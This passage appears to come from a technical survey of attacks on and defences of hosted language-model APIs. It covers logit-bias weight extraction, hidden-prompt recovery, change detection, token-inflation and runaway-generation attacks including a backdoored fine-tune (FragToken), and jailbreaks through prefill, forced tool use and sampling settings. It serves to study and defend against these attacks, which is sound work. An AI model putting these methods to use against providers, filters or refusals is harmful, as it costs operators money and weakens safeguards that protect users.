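so the outputs can't show whether the model contains W or W G. When Carlini and colleagues corrected for this using the real weights, the typical error was below 0.001.

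The method also reaches only the last layer. Earlier layers contain nonlinear steps, so their outputs don't form such simple combinations, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the method to them. In the LLaMA model above, the last layer has 32,000 × 4,096 weights, or about 131 million, roughly 2% of the total. They saw no immediate practical consequence of knowing this layer, though they thought it might help with other attacks. The width is useful mainly as a clue to a model's total size.

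Finlayson and colleagues independently developed a very similar method and did publish an estimate for GPT-3.5-turbo. They collected almost 6,000 full outputs for under $1,000, and the singular values dropped between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, since widths are often powers of two and faulty outputs can only make a model look wider. About 500 faulty outputs would explain the gap.

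That guess is less certain than the measurement behind it, because OpenAI didn't always use a power of two for the width. Babbage-002 has a width of 1,536. Finlayson and colleagues also suggested that the model used about 7 billion weights for each token, because other models with a width of 4,096 do. They acknowledged that the total could be much higher if the model used only some of its weights at a time.

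### How OpenAI and Google responded

Both teams relied on logit bias, an option that adds a chosen number to a token's logit before softmax. In the earlier example about Australia's capital, adding 3 to the logit for "Sydney" would raise its probability from 9% to 67%. On models that support the option, OpenAI accepts values from −100 to 100. Developers use it to ban unwanted words or to keep an answer within a set of choices. The services returned log-probabilities for only a few of the most likely tokens, but outsiders could use logit bias to learn about the others.

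In a blog post with the same title as their paper, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini and colleagues wrote that they had found the basic method in 2020 but realized only in October 2023 that it would work on commercial services. They notified the affected providers that December. Google changed its service after the usual 90-day waiting period, and OpenAI followed on March 3, 2024. The researchers then published the paper. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so its models weren't vulnerable.

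Both companies limited the use of logit bias together with log-probabilities. A developer in the forum thread *Logit_bias does not work now* noticed that a bias still affected which tokens OpenAI's models chose but no longer changed the log-probabilities they returned. This disrupted the developer's legitimate use of logit bias to get log-probabilities for a particular set of tokens. According to another thread, *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, developers could by then get the 20 highest log-probabilities instead of five. OpenAI had therefore blocked the cheap form of the attack while giving developers more log-probabilities.

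### Numerical precision from 20 log-probabilities

Those 20 values also revealed something about the number formats used to run the model. Computers store numbers in formats that differ in precision. Near 1, the values that the 32-bit format FP32 can store are about 0.0000001 apart. In BF16, a 16-bit format common in AI, they are about 0.008 apart, and in two common 8-bit formats they are 0.125 or 0.25 apart. Less precise formats make a model more efficient to run, and providers rarely disclose which ones they use.

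*Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2026) showed that the log-probabilities from a single request are enough to identify the numerical format of the logits. Suppose a format could store only multiples of 0.5, and three tokens had logits of 2, 1.5 and 0. Their log-probabilities would be about −0.555, −1.055 and −2.555. None of these is a multiple of 0.5, but the gaps between them are, because softmax shifts all the logits by the same amount. Real formats are more complicated because the spacing between storable values grows with their size, but 20 values are still unlikely to fit the wrong format by chance. In a longer write-up, *precision extraction*, the team estimates the chance that 20 BF16 logits would all fit an 8-bit format at around 1 in 10³⁰.

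They tried 100 prompts on each of ten hosted models. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 appeared to use FP32 logits, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 appeared to use BF16. For each model, at least 97% of the prompts gave the same result. The BF16 results are stronger evidence, because the method reports FP32 whenever no coarser format fits. It would also report FP32 for an unusual format or a late calculation in FP32. The method doesn't show how the service stores the weights.

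Zhang and colleagues consider this a minor leak, and an attacker would gain little from it. It may be more useful to customers, who could use it to detect when a provider switches to a cheaper, less precise version of a model.

### Sampling settings from text alone

Some details leak even when a service returns only text. In *Reverse-Engineering Decoding Strategies Given Blackbox Access to a Language Generation System*, Ippolito, Carlini and colleagues (2023) sampled 115 ChatGPT responses to a prompt asking for the roll of a 20-sided die, and only 14 of the 20 numbers came up. A given number would be missing from 115 rolls of a fair die only about 0.3% of the time. Either the model gave the missing numbers almost no probability, or the sampling settings had removed them.

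To identify the settings, they compared prompts with different numbers of reasonable answers. Suppose a model considers all 12 months equally likely in one sentence and all 31 days of a month equally likely in another. Top-k at 10 and top-p at 0.8 would both allow 10 months, but top-k would allow 10 days and top-p would allow 25, because top-p keeps a share of the probability instead of a fixed number of tokens.

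The researchers' estimates of k were off by about one on average when tested on systems they built from GPT-2, with k set from 1 to 500. Four prompts to ChatGPT gave estimates of top-p between 0.74 and 0.86, averaging 0.81. These are harder to trust because estimating top-p requires knowing roughly what the probabilities were before sampling, and the researchers had to take those from older GPT-3 models. They also couldn't check the answer with OpenAI.

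Naseh, Krishna and colleagues extended the idea to temperature and combinations of settings in *Stealing the Decoding Algorithms of Language Models* (2023). They identified the type of sampling almost perfectly, at a cost of $0.80 to $40 for four versions of GPT-3. Their method needs the model's original probabilities for the two most likely tokens, and they tested it on their own setups, not on a live product. A defense that disturbed the sampling shifted the estimates of temperature and top-p by about 0.1 and had little effect on a standard measure of text quality.

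Naseh and colleagues treat these settings as valuable trade secrets because companies may pay people to compare many text samples before choosing the settings. Their secrecy matters less where a service publishes its defaults or lets developers choose. Outside testers could also use the method for safety, to check whether a product still has the settings used in its refusal tests.

### Copying a model and recovering hidden prompts

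A competitor can copy much of a model's behavior by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation. Log-probabilities make each answer more informative. In the earlier example, "Sydney" had a probability of 9%. Estimating that probability to within about one percentage point from sampled text would take roughly 800 answers, while one log-probability gives it exactly. But distillation also works with text alone, so Finlayson and colleagues argue that their method makes distillation cheaper but doesn't create a new threat.

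Log-probabilities can also help recover a hidden prompt, such as a company's private system message. Any part of the prompt can influence the probabilities of later tokens, so those probabilities contain information about the prompt. In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) trained a second model to reconstruct prompts from this information.

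The best earlier method based on log-probabilities used only the first token of the answer. Nazir and colleagues used up to 64 tokens, since information about some parts of a prompt may appear only later in the answer. The small subspace made this practical. For GPT-3.5-turbo, they calculated that about 4,600 values per token would hold all the information in a full list of 100,277.

On Llama 2 7B Chat, the new method recovered 60% of a set of coding prompts word for word, compared with 17% for the best earlier method. It recovered 51% of general instructions similar to the training data, up from 23%, and 13% of a set of conversations about helpfulness and harm, up from 7%. On the newer Llama 3, it recovered only 33% of prompts exactly, even with general instructions.

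System messages were even harder to recover. On a measure of token overlap between the recovered and original prompts, the method scored 89% for general instructions but only 34% to 38% for two sets of system messages. Further training on 50 examples from each set raised this to between 44% and 51%. An attacker would learn some of the wording but probably not the whole message.

The method also works best when the attacker can train it on the target model, which Nazir and colleagues did with two million prompts. When they trained it on Llama 2 and applied it to Mistral 7B, the prompts it reconstructed shared 38% of tokens with the originals, compared with 61% for a method that used only text.

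Withholding log-probabilities therefore wouldn't keep prompts secret. *PTP* (2026) describes another approach that needs no logits. It trains a model to predict text backward, from the answer to the prompt, using only text that the original model produced. A company should avoid putting passwords or private data in a system message, even if its provider withholds log-probabilities.

### Detecting silent changes

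Providers often give a model a fixed version name, which suggests that the model won't change, but customers have little way to check. A provider might retrain the model, lower its numerical precision or edit a hidden system message, and any of these could affect how often it refuses requests. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) cites three incidents in 2025 when a modified system message reached users of Grok, xAI's chatbot, on the platform X. xAI blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

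Their method sends the single letter "x" to a service and records the log-probabilities for the first token of the answer. It repeats this many times, because the values vary slightly with the hardware and with whatever other requests the server is processing. If āᵢ is the average log-probability of token i in one period, b̄ᵢ is its average in another, and n is the number of tokens, the difference between the periods is

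S = (1/n) Σᵢ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|.

For example, if the averages were −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41 in one week and −0.48, −1.30 and −2.20 in the next, S would be (0.07 + 0.11 + 0.21) / 3 = 0.13. To test whether this could be chance, the method repeatedly shuffles the answers between the two weeks and recalculates S. If hardly any shuffle gives an S of at least 0.13, the service has probably changed.

Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered versions of each of five open-weight models and compared three ways of detecting the changes. Accuracy here is the chance that an altered model scores higher than an unaltered one, so guessing would give 50%. The costs are for hourly checks at GPT-4.1's prices.

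| Method | Accuracy | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities of one token | 91.5% | $0.14 |
| Scores on an algebra test | 87.8% | $332 |
| Comparison of longer answers | 67.0% | $146 |

The first two methods are so close in accuracy that the difference may be chance, but their costs differ enormously. Log-probabilities could reveal even a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. All three methods performed poorly on LoRA, a lighter form of fine-tuning that changes the weights much less.

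They then watched 189 hosted versions of models from ten providers for more than four months, with a deliberately high threshold for raising an alarm. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, where customers might expect more stability, and none in the 19 OpenAI models they watched. No provider confirmed a change. Of the four they contacted, two didn't reply and two declined to give details, though one said it made changes regularly.

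An alarm doesn't show what changed or whether the model became less safe. One of the 37 was probably a superficial tokenizer change. But a refusal rate measured on a hosted model may be out of date after any change, so a tester can use a cheap alarm to decide when to repeat the expensive tests. A dishonest provider could try to recognize the monitoring requests and answer them with the old model, but someone might notice that the model behaves differently on other requests.

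The subspace of a model's outputs can help narrow down the cause. In the five-token model, a new hidden prompt would move the logits to another point on the same plane, while changing W would normally tilt the plane. Finlayson and colleagues interpret the combinations as follows:

| Logits | Subspace | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | No update |
| Changed | Same | A new hidden prompt, or training that left the last layer unchanged |
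| Changed | Changed in only a few directions | LoRA fine-tuning |
| Changed | Changed throughout | Fine-tuning of the whole model |

They supported part of this with saved versions of Pythia, a family of open models. An output from one version fitted only that version's subspace, not those of the versions saved just before and after it. The same check could expose a company that sells access to someone else's open-weight model under a false name, unless the company had first fine-tuned the model, even slightly. But the check requires full outputs, which cost far more to collect than the top few log-probabilities, and providers have since made them harder to obtain.

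Finlayson and colleagues argue that the leak is more of a feature than a bug, because knowing a model's width doesn't let a competitor rebuild it or improve their own, while being able to detect changes makes providers more accountable. Carlini and colleagues are more cautious, because later attacks might recover more than one layer. The published evidence so far supports Finlayson and colleagues' view of the harm. Two years of further work has improved numerical precision and prompt recovery, but neither advance helps recover the rest of the weights.

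### What each defense blocks

| Defense | What it blocks | What it leaves possible | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove logit bias | Known ways to recover the width and last layer | Finding the precision; monitoring | Developers can't ban or favor tokens |
| Replace logit bias with a list of banned tokens | Recovery of the last layer | Finding the precision; monitoring | Developers can't favor tokens |
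| Don't allow logit bias and log-probabilities together | The cheap form of last-layer recovery | The same attack at about ten times the cost | Breaks some legitimate tools |
| Withhold log-probabilities | Finding the precision; cheap monitoring | Last-layer recovery through logit bias; methods that use only text | Customers lose a way to check the service |
| Add noise to the values | Finding the precision; last-layer recovery if there is enough noise | Monitoring, with less sensitivity | Less accurate probabilities |
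| Redesign the last layer | Recovery of the width and last layer | Monitoring | More computation, or training a new model |

Removing logit bias is the most direct fix for the 2024 attacks, and Nazir and colleagues note that it would also block their method of recovering prompts. Withholding log-probabilities while keeping logit bias is a worse choice, because it removes the cheapest way to detect changes to a model and still lets attackers recover the last layer, though more slowly. The cost of this slower method may not deter them. Finlayson and colleagues point out that one person could pay to map a model's subspace and publish the result, which would make it much cheaper for everyone else to obtain full outputs.

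A provider could also disguise the width. Carlini and colleagues added false dimensions to GPT-2 Small, which made its width look like 1,024 instead of 768. This barely affects the model's predictions, but it hides only the width. Limiting requests that use logit bias is harder, because an attacker can spread them over many accounts. To link those accounts, the provider would have to monitor its customers more closely.

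The attacks and the monitoring mostly need different information. Recovering the last layer requires information about thousands of tokens, while Chauvin and colleagues needed between 5 and 20 log-probabilities per answer. A service could return that many, keep logit bias from affecting them and add a little noise to hide the precision. Monitoring would probably still work, since averaging 24 answers reduces independent noise by a factor of about five. After March 2024, OpenAI did nearly the same, but without the noise. By 2026, according to *precision extraction*, no frontier model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic returned log-probabilities.

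## What happens when generation does not stop when it should?

If a model never makes the end token likely, it keeps generating until something outside the weights stops it, and each extra token costs someone money.

### Who decides when an answer ends

Different parties control the three usual stop conditions. Training determines the probability the model gives the end token after a given text. The developer who sends a request chooses any stop sequences, and the server checks the output for them. The developer usually also sets a length limit, up to the maximum the server's operator allows.

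Suppose a developer sets "###" as a stop sequence because their prompts use it to separate examples. A user asks for a bread recipe in Markdown, a text format that uses "###" for small headings. The model writes an introductory sentence, then starts the ingredients heading with "###". The server stops there and returns only the introduction. vLLM removes the stop sequence from the output by default, so the user can't see why the recipe is missing. If the model had been quoting a web page, the page's author could have cut the answer short by putting "###" in the text, without access to any settings.

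With reasoning models, this can happen before the answer starts. In the OpenAI forum thread *I'm getting "400 Unsupported parameter"*, a user points out that a model told to end with a certain marker may write that marker while planning its answer, and so return nothing. In *Does o1-mini officially support the "stop" parameter?*, another user's tests produced a server error for this reason.

Developers may also struggle to detect a shortened answer. Anthropic reports separate stop reasons for a natural end and a stop sequence, but OpenAI's *Chat* reference page lists a single value for both. A program that relies on that value can't tell a complete answer from one that a stop sequence cut short.

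### Why longer answers cost more

The model runs its weights once for every new token, so *ChronoPatch* (2026) treats the cost of an answer as roughly proportional to its length in tokens. The cost of each step also rises as the text gets longer, as Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, a survey, because the model has to reread stored results for all the earlier tokens. For a prompt of n tokens and an answer of m tokens, a simple formula for the total is

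cost = a·m + b·(n·m + m(m + 1)/2),

where a is the cost of running the weights once and b is the cost of rereading one earlier token. With a prompt of 1,000 tokens, a at 1 and b at 0.0001, an answer of 500 tokens costs about 563 and one of 5,000 tokens costs about 6,750. The second answer is 10 times as long but costs 12 times as much.

Customers of hosted models usually pay by the token. *OverThink* (2025) contrasts GPT-3.5, at $1.50 per million output tokens, with GPT-5.5 Pro, at $270. The comparison is between an early, cheap model and a premium one, but it shows how much a long answer can now cost. Reasoning models can also use more than seven times as many tokens as other models on the same task.

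### Measured increases from 2021 to 2026

Research on this kind of attack is older than today's chatbots. In 2021, Shumailov and colleagues introduced "sponge examples", inputs meant to make a model do as much work as possible. According to *Inducing Overthink* (2026), sponge examples increased energy use and delay by up to 6,000 times in real translation services. Gu and colleagues mention one later attempt that failed to reproduce the original results.

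The table gives some increases from their survey, with the last row from *ReasoningBomb* (2026).

| Year | Target | Measure | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | A translation service | Response time | From 1 millisecond to 6 seconds |
| 2024 | Language models | Response time | 4 to 33 times |
| 2025 | Open-weight models | Length of answer | 2 to 13 times |
| 2025 | Reasoning models | Reasoning tokens | Up to 46 times |
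| 2026 | Hosted reasoning models | Tokens generated | 50 to 100 times |
| 2026 | Ten models, eight of them reasoning models | Tokens generated | 6.3 to 6.9 times |

These figures don't show a trend, because each study used a different baseline of ordinary requests. In *ReasoningBomb*, the most effective version of the attack produced an average of 18,759 tokens. That was 16 times as many as one set of ordinary questions needed and 4.4 times as many as another, but only 1.57 times as many as mathematics competition problems. A service therefore can't treat a long answer as proof of an attack.

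The length limit also affects the figures. If ordinary answers have 200 tokens and the limit is 2,000, an attack can make them at most 10 times as long. With a limit of 20,000, the same attack could make them up to 100 times as long. Gu and colleagues cite a count in which 1,370 of 1,455 public translation models had limits of 500 to 600 tokens, far more than a typical translation needs.

### Whether other users have to wait

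A long answer costs money but may barely slow down other users. In *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3 8B on vLLM with a mix of requests, half to three quarters of which prolonged generation. Other users waited about 3% to 5.7% longer for their first token, and each later token took about 7% longer.

They attribute this to continuous batching, in which the server admits a new request as soon as any running request finishes. Under the older method, a short request might have to wait for the longest one in its group to finish. The protection holds only while the server has spare memory, because every unfinished answer uses some. The test also used a small model on a single type of graphics processor.

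For an agent, generation is only part of the work. If one step normally takes a share f of the total time and an attack makes that step A times as long, Gu and colleagues calculate that the whole task takes

1 + f(A − 1)

times as long. Suppose an agent spends half its time generating text and half waiting for websites. If generation takes seven times as long, the task takes four times as long. An application that gives up after five times the usual duration would still get its result, and would fail only if A exceeded 9.

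### Normal-looking text in more tokens

Most of these attacks make the answer or the reasoning noticeably longer. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed in *FragToken* that an attacker can raise the cost without lengthening the text. In their attack, a contractor fine-tunes a model for a company, which then serves it to users. The tokenizer stays the same, but the model has learned to write in more, smaller tokens, which the server joins into normal text.

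In one example, the altered model used 19 tokens to write "She is as beautiful as a rainbow." The canonical tokenization of that sentence has 8. The researchers measure the effect by dividing the number of tokens generated by the number in the canonical tokenization of the same text. These are the results on three standard tests, with accuracy in percent before and after the change:

| Model | Tokens relative to canonical | Average accuracy | Accuracy in mathematics |
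|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.46 | 81.9 → 80.4 | 84.5 → 78.5 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 2.23 | 82.3 → 81.6 | 79.9 → 74.7 |
| Falcon3 7B | 2.09 | 83.5 → 82.1 | 88.7 → 83.9 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 1.99 | 68.7 → 75.4 | 81.7 → 78.7 |

Average accuracy changed little on three of the models and rose on OLMo 2, mainly because of one set of science questions. But every model lost 3 to 6 points in mathematics, so a company that compared the delivered model with the original might notice a problem.

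An answer that normally takes 500 tokens would take 995 at a ratio of 1.99 and 1,230 at 2.46. If a company spends $2 to generate a million tokens and serves a million such answers a day, its daily cost would rise from $1,000 to between $1,990 and $2,460. The cost could be higher in everyday use. On requests like those in its training data, the altered Llama model reached a ratio of 4.01, which would turn 500 tokens into about 2,000.

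A limit on visible length doesn't prevent this because the text doesn't get longer. In a test with 50 requests, the average answer shrank from 1,501 to 1,347 characters while the number of tokens rose from 326 to 834. Generation took 2.44 times as long. Answers of either average length would pass a 3,000-character limit.

A token limit caps how much the model generates, but it can also cut off the user's answer. A limit of 1,000 tokens would end the 1,230-token answer about four fifths of the way through, although the original model could have finished it in about 500 tokens.

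FragToken also doesn't depend on malicious requests, because it affects every user's request. Wang and colleagues compared it with seven other attacks when only 10% of requests came from an attacker. FragToken raised total generation time to 2.56 times normal. The strongest of the other attacks raised it to 1.88 times, and the rest to at most 1.21 times. Changing the temperature or top-p made almost no difference.

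Five existing detectors together flagged 18% of the altered model's requests and answers and 22% of the original model's. They looked for strange requests, repeated phrases and internal signs of looping. None compared the number of tokens with the amount of text, although that comparison shows the attack most clearly.

### Evidence on refusals and filters

There is little published evidence that stop conditions affect refusals. The most direct evidence is in *Enhancing Jailbreak Attack Against Large Language Models through Silent Tokens* (2024), where Yu, Luo and colleagues found that end tokens inside a request could weaken refusals in older open-weight models. End tokens are control tokens, so an encoder that keeps control tokens out of messages prevents this attack.

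Two other papers are less directly relevant. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) examined a model after fine-tuning on harmful examples. In one group of ten requests where the model was moderately likely to begin with a refusal, nine answers opened with a refusal and then continued with harmful content. An opening refusal therefore doesn't guarantee a safe answer, but the experiment changed the weights, not the stop conditions. *A2D* (2025) uses the end token as a defense. It trains diffusion language models, which fill in missing tokens in any order instead of writing from left to right, to produce end tokens in place of harmful text.

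None of these studies measures how stop sequences or length limits affect refusal rates, or whether those settings help harmful replies get past a filter. Developers who test refusals could fill part of this gap by recording why each answer stopped. Otherwise, they might judge a harmful answer safe because the length limit cut it off early.

There is better evidence that attackers can slow down the filters themselves. Gu and colleagues attacked filters that reason before giving a verdict, making them generate 13 to 63 times as many tokens and take up to 148 times as long. The service must then delay the request, reject it or let it through unchecked.

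### Limits on tokens, time and spending

| Control | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Token limit per answer | Any answer that runs too long, whatever the cause | Extra cost below the limit; many separate calls |
| Limit on visible length | Long text | Hidden reasoning; FragToken |
| Time limit | Slow answers and slow tools | Extra work that finishes in time |
| Spending limit | Total cost across many requests | Which request caused the cost |
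| Repetition detection | Looping text | Long reasoning that doesn't repeat; FragToken |
| Tokens per character | FragToken | Long answers in normal tokens |

A token limit is the most dependable of these controls because it works without detecting the attack. In its own tests, *ReasoningBomb* evaded the detectors at least 98.4% of the time. Gu and colleagues also describe attacks that alter a model's training data or a few bits of its weights so that it never produces an end token. A limit enforced by the server still stops such a model. An instruction to be brief guarantees nothing, since the model may not follow it.

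The right token limit depends on the task. A service that sorts emails into categories needs only a few tokens per answer, so a low limit does no harm. A reasoning model has no natural maximum, and a limit low enough to block an attack could also cut off answers to the hardest legitimate questions. vLLM lets developers set a separate limit for reasoning, which leaves room for the final answer.

Agents need a limit on the whole task, because each call can stay within its own limit while the total keeps growing. One attack in the survey raised an agent's cost per request by up to 658 times through repeated tool use. Strands Agents, a software kit for building agents, can limit output tokens, total tokens and the number of turns across a run.

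Time limits cover delays that token limits miss, and IBM documents a service that reports reaching a time limit as a separate stop reason. But the same answer takes longer on a busy server, so a strict time limit can cut off ordinary users' answers when demand is highest.

A spending limit caps the bill, but an attacker can use it to cause an outage. At $270 per million tokens, an answer of 18,759 tokens costs about $5. Ten such answers would use up a daily limit of $50, and the application would then stop working for everyone. Separate limits for each user would limit the damage, unless the attacker can open many accounts. Stopping an answer early doesn't always avoid the charge. When a filter interrupts a reply on Anthropic's service, the customer still pays for the tokens already generated.

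Repetition detection ends some runaway answers well before the token limit. For example, vLLM can stop generation when the same sequence of tokens recurs a set number of times. This doesn't help with reasoning that continues without repeating itself, so *When Reasoning Goes Astray* (2026) monitors the model's internal attention patterns to distinguish excessive reflection from looping.

Monitoring tokens per character would catch FragToken. In the test with 50 requests, the original model averaged about 0.22 tokens per character and the altered one about 0.62. A fixed threshold would cause false alarms in languages that the tokenizer normally breaks into small pieces. The server could avoid this by running its tokenizer on each finished answer and comparing that token count with the number of tokens the model generated. Unaltered models had a ratio of 1.00 in all of Wang and colleagues' tests,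 so even a modest increase should stand out. An attacker could aim for a smaller increase to escape notice, but would then do less damage.

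## What is gained and lost by taking controls away from users?

Developers can still limit the length of a hosted model's answer, but they are losing control over how the model generates it. By late 2026, many of the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google rejected or ignored sampling settings, and some no longer accepted prefill. These restrictions make several attacks harder, but they remove options that developers and safety testers used.

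### What developers can no longer set

Anthropic removed its options gradually. As recently as January 2025, it extended prefill to let developers use it with tools. The table lists the main restrictions since then, taken from Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*.

| Date | Claude model | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
| August 5, 2025 | Opus 4.1 | Accepts temperature or top-p, but not both |
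| February 5, 2026 | Opus 4.6 | No prefill |
| April 16, 2026 | Opus 4.7 | Error for any non-default temperature, top-p or top-k |
| June 30, 2026 | Sonnet 5 | The same error |
| September 2026 | Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 | No forced tool use |
| October 7, 2026 | Haiku 5.5 | Possible errors for prefill and for sampling settings |

Forced tool use is an option that makes a model call a tool instead of answering in text. In August 2026, Anthropic also removed temperature, top-p and top-k from its Python library, although some older models still accepted them.

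Anthropic has restricted changes to past reasoning too. When an application continues a conversation, it sends the model's earlier reasoning back in a protected block. With Claude Fable 5.2, the request fails if the application has edited the system message or a turn before that reasoning.

OpenAI's restrictions depend on whether the model reasons before answering. Its developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, lists temperature, top-p and log-probabilities as unsupported unless reasoning is off. Developers can turn reasoning off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, so they can't use these options with those two models.

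OpenAI's general reference page, *Create chat completion*, still lists all these options, along with logit bias and forced tool use, but warns that support varies by model. Microsoft offers OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud. Its page covering models up to GPT-5.5 gives a longer list of options that reasoning models don't accept, including logit bias and the penalties that discourage a model from repeating itself.

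In November 2025, Google warned in its *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* that a temperature below 1 could cause looping or weaker reasoning. Later, in *What's new in Gemini 3.5 Flash*, it strongly recommended leaving temperature, top-p and top-k unchanged. Gemini 3.6 Flash, released in July 2026, ignores custom values for all three, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*. It also returns an error if a request ends with a model turn, which prevents developers from prefilling an answer that way. Vincent Schmalbach, a software developer, reports that Google plans for future generations to return errors for the sampling settings too.

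### Possible reasons

Anthropic's release notes don't explain these removals, and OpenAI's guide doesn't explain its restrictions. AI Beat (2026), a small news site, attributes the change in Opus 4.7 to a view that prompting controls output more reliably. But the sentence it quotes from Anthropic's migration guide only advises developers to omit the settings and "use prompting to guide the model's behavior".

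The clearest published reason for taking controls away is Google's warning about looping, which is a quality concern. The warning is plausible because greedy decoding made GPT-2 repeat itself in most passages, and reasoning models write much longer texts. Developers also often train reasoning models on their own sampled answers, and a model trained this way at one temperature may do worse at another.

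OpenAI's rule also suggests that reasoning is the main issue, because it allows the sampling settings when reasoning is off. The company would have little reason to do that if it mainly wanted to block attacks through those settings. Prefill also fits badly with reasoning, because it starts the answer before the model has reasoned. Anthropic dropped prefill in the same release that recommended adaptive thinking, in which the model decides how much to reason.

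Providers may have removed access to log-probabilities to protect commercial secrets, since log-probabilities make a model cheaper to copy. Safety may have influenced any of these decisions, but the published documents don't establish that it did.

### What attackers lose

Removing prefill probably brings the largest gain. On most of the recent open-weight models that Struppek and colleagues tested, prefill worked far better than repeating the request. Recovery training reduces this weakness but doesn't eliminate it. These results don't show how vulnerable Claude was, but a service that rejects prefill blocks the attack even if the weights remain vulnerable. Developers can still write earlier assistant turns, but the model begins its new turn in its own words and has another chance to refuse.

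Ending forced tool use may help for a similar reason, because a model that must call a tool can't refuse in ordinary text. Anthropic recommends strict tool use instead, which guarantees the format of a tool call but doesn't force the model to make one. OpenAI still lists forced tool use, but its replies have a separate field for refusals, so a program at least has a place to look for one.

Fixing the temperature achieves less. In the earlier example with two possible openings, the compliant one had a probability of 11.9% at temperature 2 and 1.8% at temperature 1. An attacker would need 6 attempts for an even chance of success at temperature 2 and 39 at temperature 1. This slows the attack, but 39 short requests cost little. OpenAI's reference page lists an option to request up to 128 answers at once. On a model that accepts it, a single request for 128 answers at temperature 1 would have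 a 90% chance of returning at least one compliant answer.

Providers can deal with repeated attempts more directly by restricting the users who make them. OpenAI lets applications attach a stable identifier for each user, which helps it detect misuse. In October 2026, Anthropic launched user profiles, which let it restrict one customer of a platform instead of the whole platform. An attacker with many accounts could still get around both measures.

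### A watermark that depends on sampling

Some safeguards work through sampling, so changing the settings can weaken them. Anthropic's newer models watermark their text with a hidden pattern that shows Claude was probably involved in writing it. *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that the company adopted it to comply with the EU AI Act.

Normally, a language model picks at random between words that would fit equally well. With the watermark, a secret key and the preceding few words determine the choice instead. The choices still look random to a reader, but someone with the key can check whether they match it.

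On November 3, 2026, Anthropic warned that text from Claude Sonnet 4.6 might lack the watermark if a request used a non-default temperature, top-p or top-k. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* now gives this warning for six older models, including Sonnet 4.6. It doesn't give the warning for Opus 4.7, Sonnet 5 or Haiku 5.5, which restrict these settings.

Anthropic's explanation of the watermark doesn't discuss sampling settings, but the method suggests why they matter. The key can influence the text only where there is a choice to make. Entropy measures how much choice there is:

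H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

In the example about Australia's capital, H for the three possible first tokens is 1.20 bits at temperature 1 and 0.64 bits at temperature 0.5. A detector would therefore need more text at the lower temperature. With greedy decoding, the key has no effect on which token is chosen.

The watermark can't be missing at high temperatures because the model has too few tokens to choose from, since the entropy H rises to 1.47 bits at temperature 2. Perhaps the watermarking software on the older models supports only the default settings.

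Anthropic restricted the settings in Opus 4.7 four months before it described the watermark, so the watermark isn't an obvious motive, though Anthropic could have been preparing for the law. Either way, a provider that fixes the settings has to make the watermark work with only one combination of them.

### Applications that stopped working

Removing an option can break every program that uses it. AI Beat notes that many programs fixed the temperature at 0 to get consistent answers, and requests with that setting fail on Opus 4.7.

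Older versions of LiteLLM, a package that connects programs to several companies' models, recognized OpenAI's reasoning models by names beginning with "gpt-5". They therefore sent temperature settings to GPT-6 Astra unchanged, and OpenAI rejected the requests. In a bug report for the website software Drupal, siva01 describes an AI assistant that failed with GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 because it sent a top-p value.

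Developers also struggled to find out which models accepted which settings. In the OpenAI forum thread *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, one developer inferred from the documentation that GPT-5.2 accepted temperature and top-p but GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 did not. This seems to conflict with the Drupal report, but both could be right if support depended on whether reasoning was on, as it does with GPT-6.

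The replacements cover some of the old uses. Anthropic's structured outputs, which guarantee an answer in a chosen format, came out of beta a week before the company dropped prefill. They can replace prefill for programmers who used it to get a fixed data format, but not for those who used it to resume an answer that a length limit had cut off.

In place of the sampling settings, Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.7 Flash* suggests changing how much the model reasons or requiring a fixed output format. A format controls the shape of an answer but leaves much of its content open, so it does little to help a company that wants the same answer every time or a writer who wants more varied stories.

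### Tests that outsiders can no longer run

Developers can usually repair a broken application by deleting the unsupported settings. Safety testers have a more lasting problem, because a hosted model still uses temperature and other sampling settings that only the provider can change. They can measure refusals at the current defaults, but the result may not hold if the provider changes those defaults.

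In May 2025, Anthropic lowered the default top-p for all its models from 0.999 to 0.99. Suppose a refusal opening has a probability of 99.5% and a compliant one has 0.5%. With top-p at 0.999, the compliant opening appears about once in 200 attempts. With top-p at 0.99, the refusal alone exceeds the cutoff, so the compliant opening can't appear. Developers could undo that change by setting top-p themselves, and testers could compare the two values, but neither is possible with Opus 4.7.

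Testers can also draw false conclusions when a service silently ignores their settings. Suppose a tester sends 500 requests at temperature 1 and 500 at temperature 2 to the model from the earlier example with two possible openings. If the service applied the settings, about 9 answers would be compliant at temperature 1 and 60 at temperature 2. If it ignored them and always used temperature 1, about 9 answers would be compliant both times, and the tester might conclude that temperature doesn't affect safety.

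An error message prevents this mistake, but software between the tester and the provider can hide the message. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many companies' models, ignores sampling settings for Opus 4.7, while Anthropic's own service would return an error. Before comparing temperatures, a tester should check that changing the setting changes how varied the answers are.

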